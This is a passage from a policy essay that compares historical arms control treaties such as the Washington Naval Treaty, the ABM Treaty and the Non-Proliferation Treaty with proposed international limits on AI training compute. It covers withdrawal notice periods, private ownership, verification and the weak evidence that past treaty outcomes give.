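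Each government left openly, after its alternative had improved or after it came to believe that it had. North Korea had also cheated, but cheating played little part in the American and Japanese departures. These departures fit the sceptics' argument that no limit can outlast a large enough shift in alternatives. They don't support the stronger claim that limits fail quickly, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force for more than half a century.

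### How AI compute differs

Earlier treaties gave their members time to react because the weapons took years to build. The table compares building times with the notice a member had to give before leaving:

| Agreement | Time to build what it limits | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | About three years for a battleship | Two years |
| ABM Treaty | Six years from the Senate's vote to a working Safeguard site | Six months |
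| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About four years for the first Soviet bomb | Three months |
| Finke's proposed limit on training compute | Four months for a large data centre, at the fastest | Four months |

If the data centres already exist, the time available under a compute cap is even shorter than four months. By the MIRI proposal's optimistic figures for chip performance, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Developing a decisive new model would take much longer, but a government leaving the cap could start without building anything first.

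Private ownership also makes AI harder to bargain over. Governments owned the battleships and bombs, so they could scrap them without shareholders' consent. Bell Laboratories, the main contractor for the Safeguard missile-defence system, doubted that the system would do much good and didn't want more such contracts. Nvidia and OpenAI have far more reason than Bell Laboratories did to fight a limit, because it would restrict their main business. Zaidi and Dafoe expect private companies to keep advancing AI whatever governments do. That is probably too strong for companies that depend on chips their governments can restrict.

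The ABM Treaty relied on satellites to check compliance, and large data centres are at least as easy to find as the radars it limited. Defining what to ban was harder than checking compliance. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, feared that a treaty listing only launchers, interceptors and radars would allow new kinds of defence, such as lasers. The final treaty therefore also banned systems based at sea, in the air or in space, whatever technology they used. A compute cap that ignores better algorithms has a similar gap.

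Zaidi and Dafoe also note that once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. They see no obvious point at which better AI would similarly stop being useful. Nuclear powers could accept a ceiling because they already had enough warheads, but a government that always gains from better AI would have more reason to want a ceiling on compute raised.

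Three of the four proposals became treaties, but that is very weak evidence about the odds for a compute cap. Historians write much more about negotiations that succeeded or failed memorably than about those that never began because both governments preferred their alternatives. Coe and Vaynman began by observing that rivals rarely agree to limit arms at all. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and recommend learning from how officials reasoned rather than relying on how it ended.

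The treaties that governments did sign also tended to limit weapons that someone was reluctant to fund. Congress balked at funding battleships and, later, the Safeguard missile defence system, and Soviet planners had lost faith in their own missile defences. The powers left cruisers largely unrestricted in 1922 and MIRVs unrestricted in 1972, then raced to build them. Advanced AI chips are more like MIRVs than Safeguard, because they are among the things Washington and Beijing most want more of.
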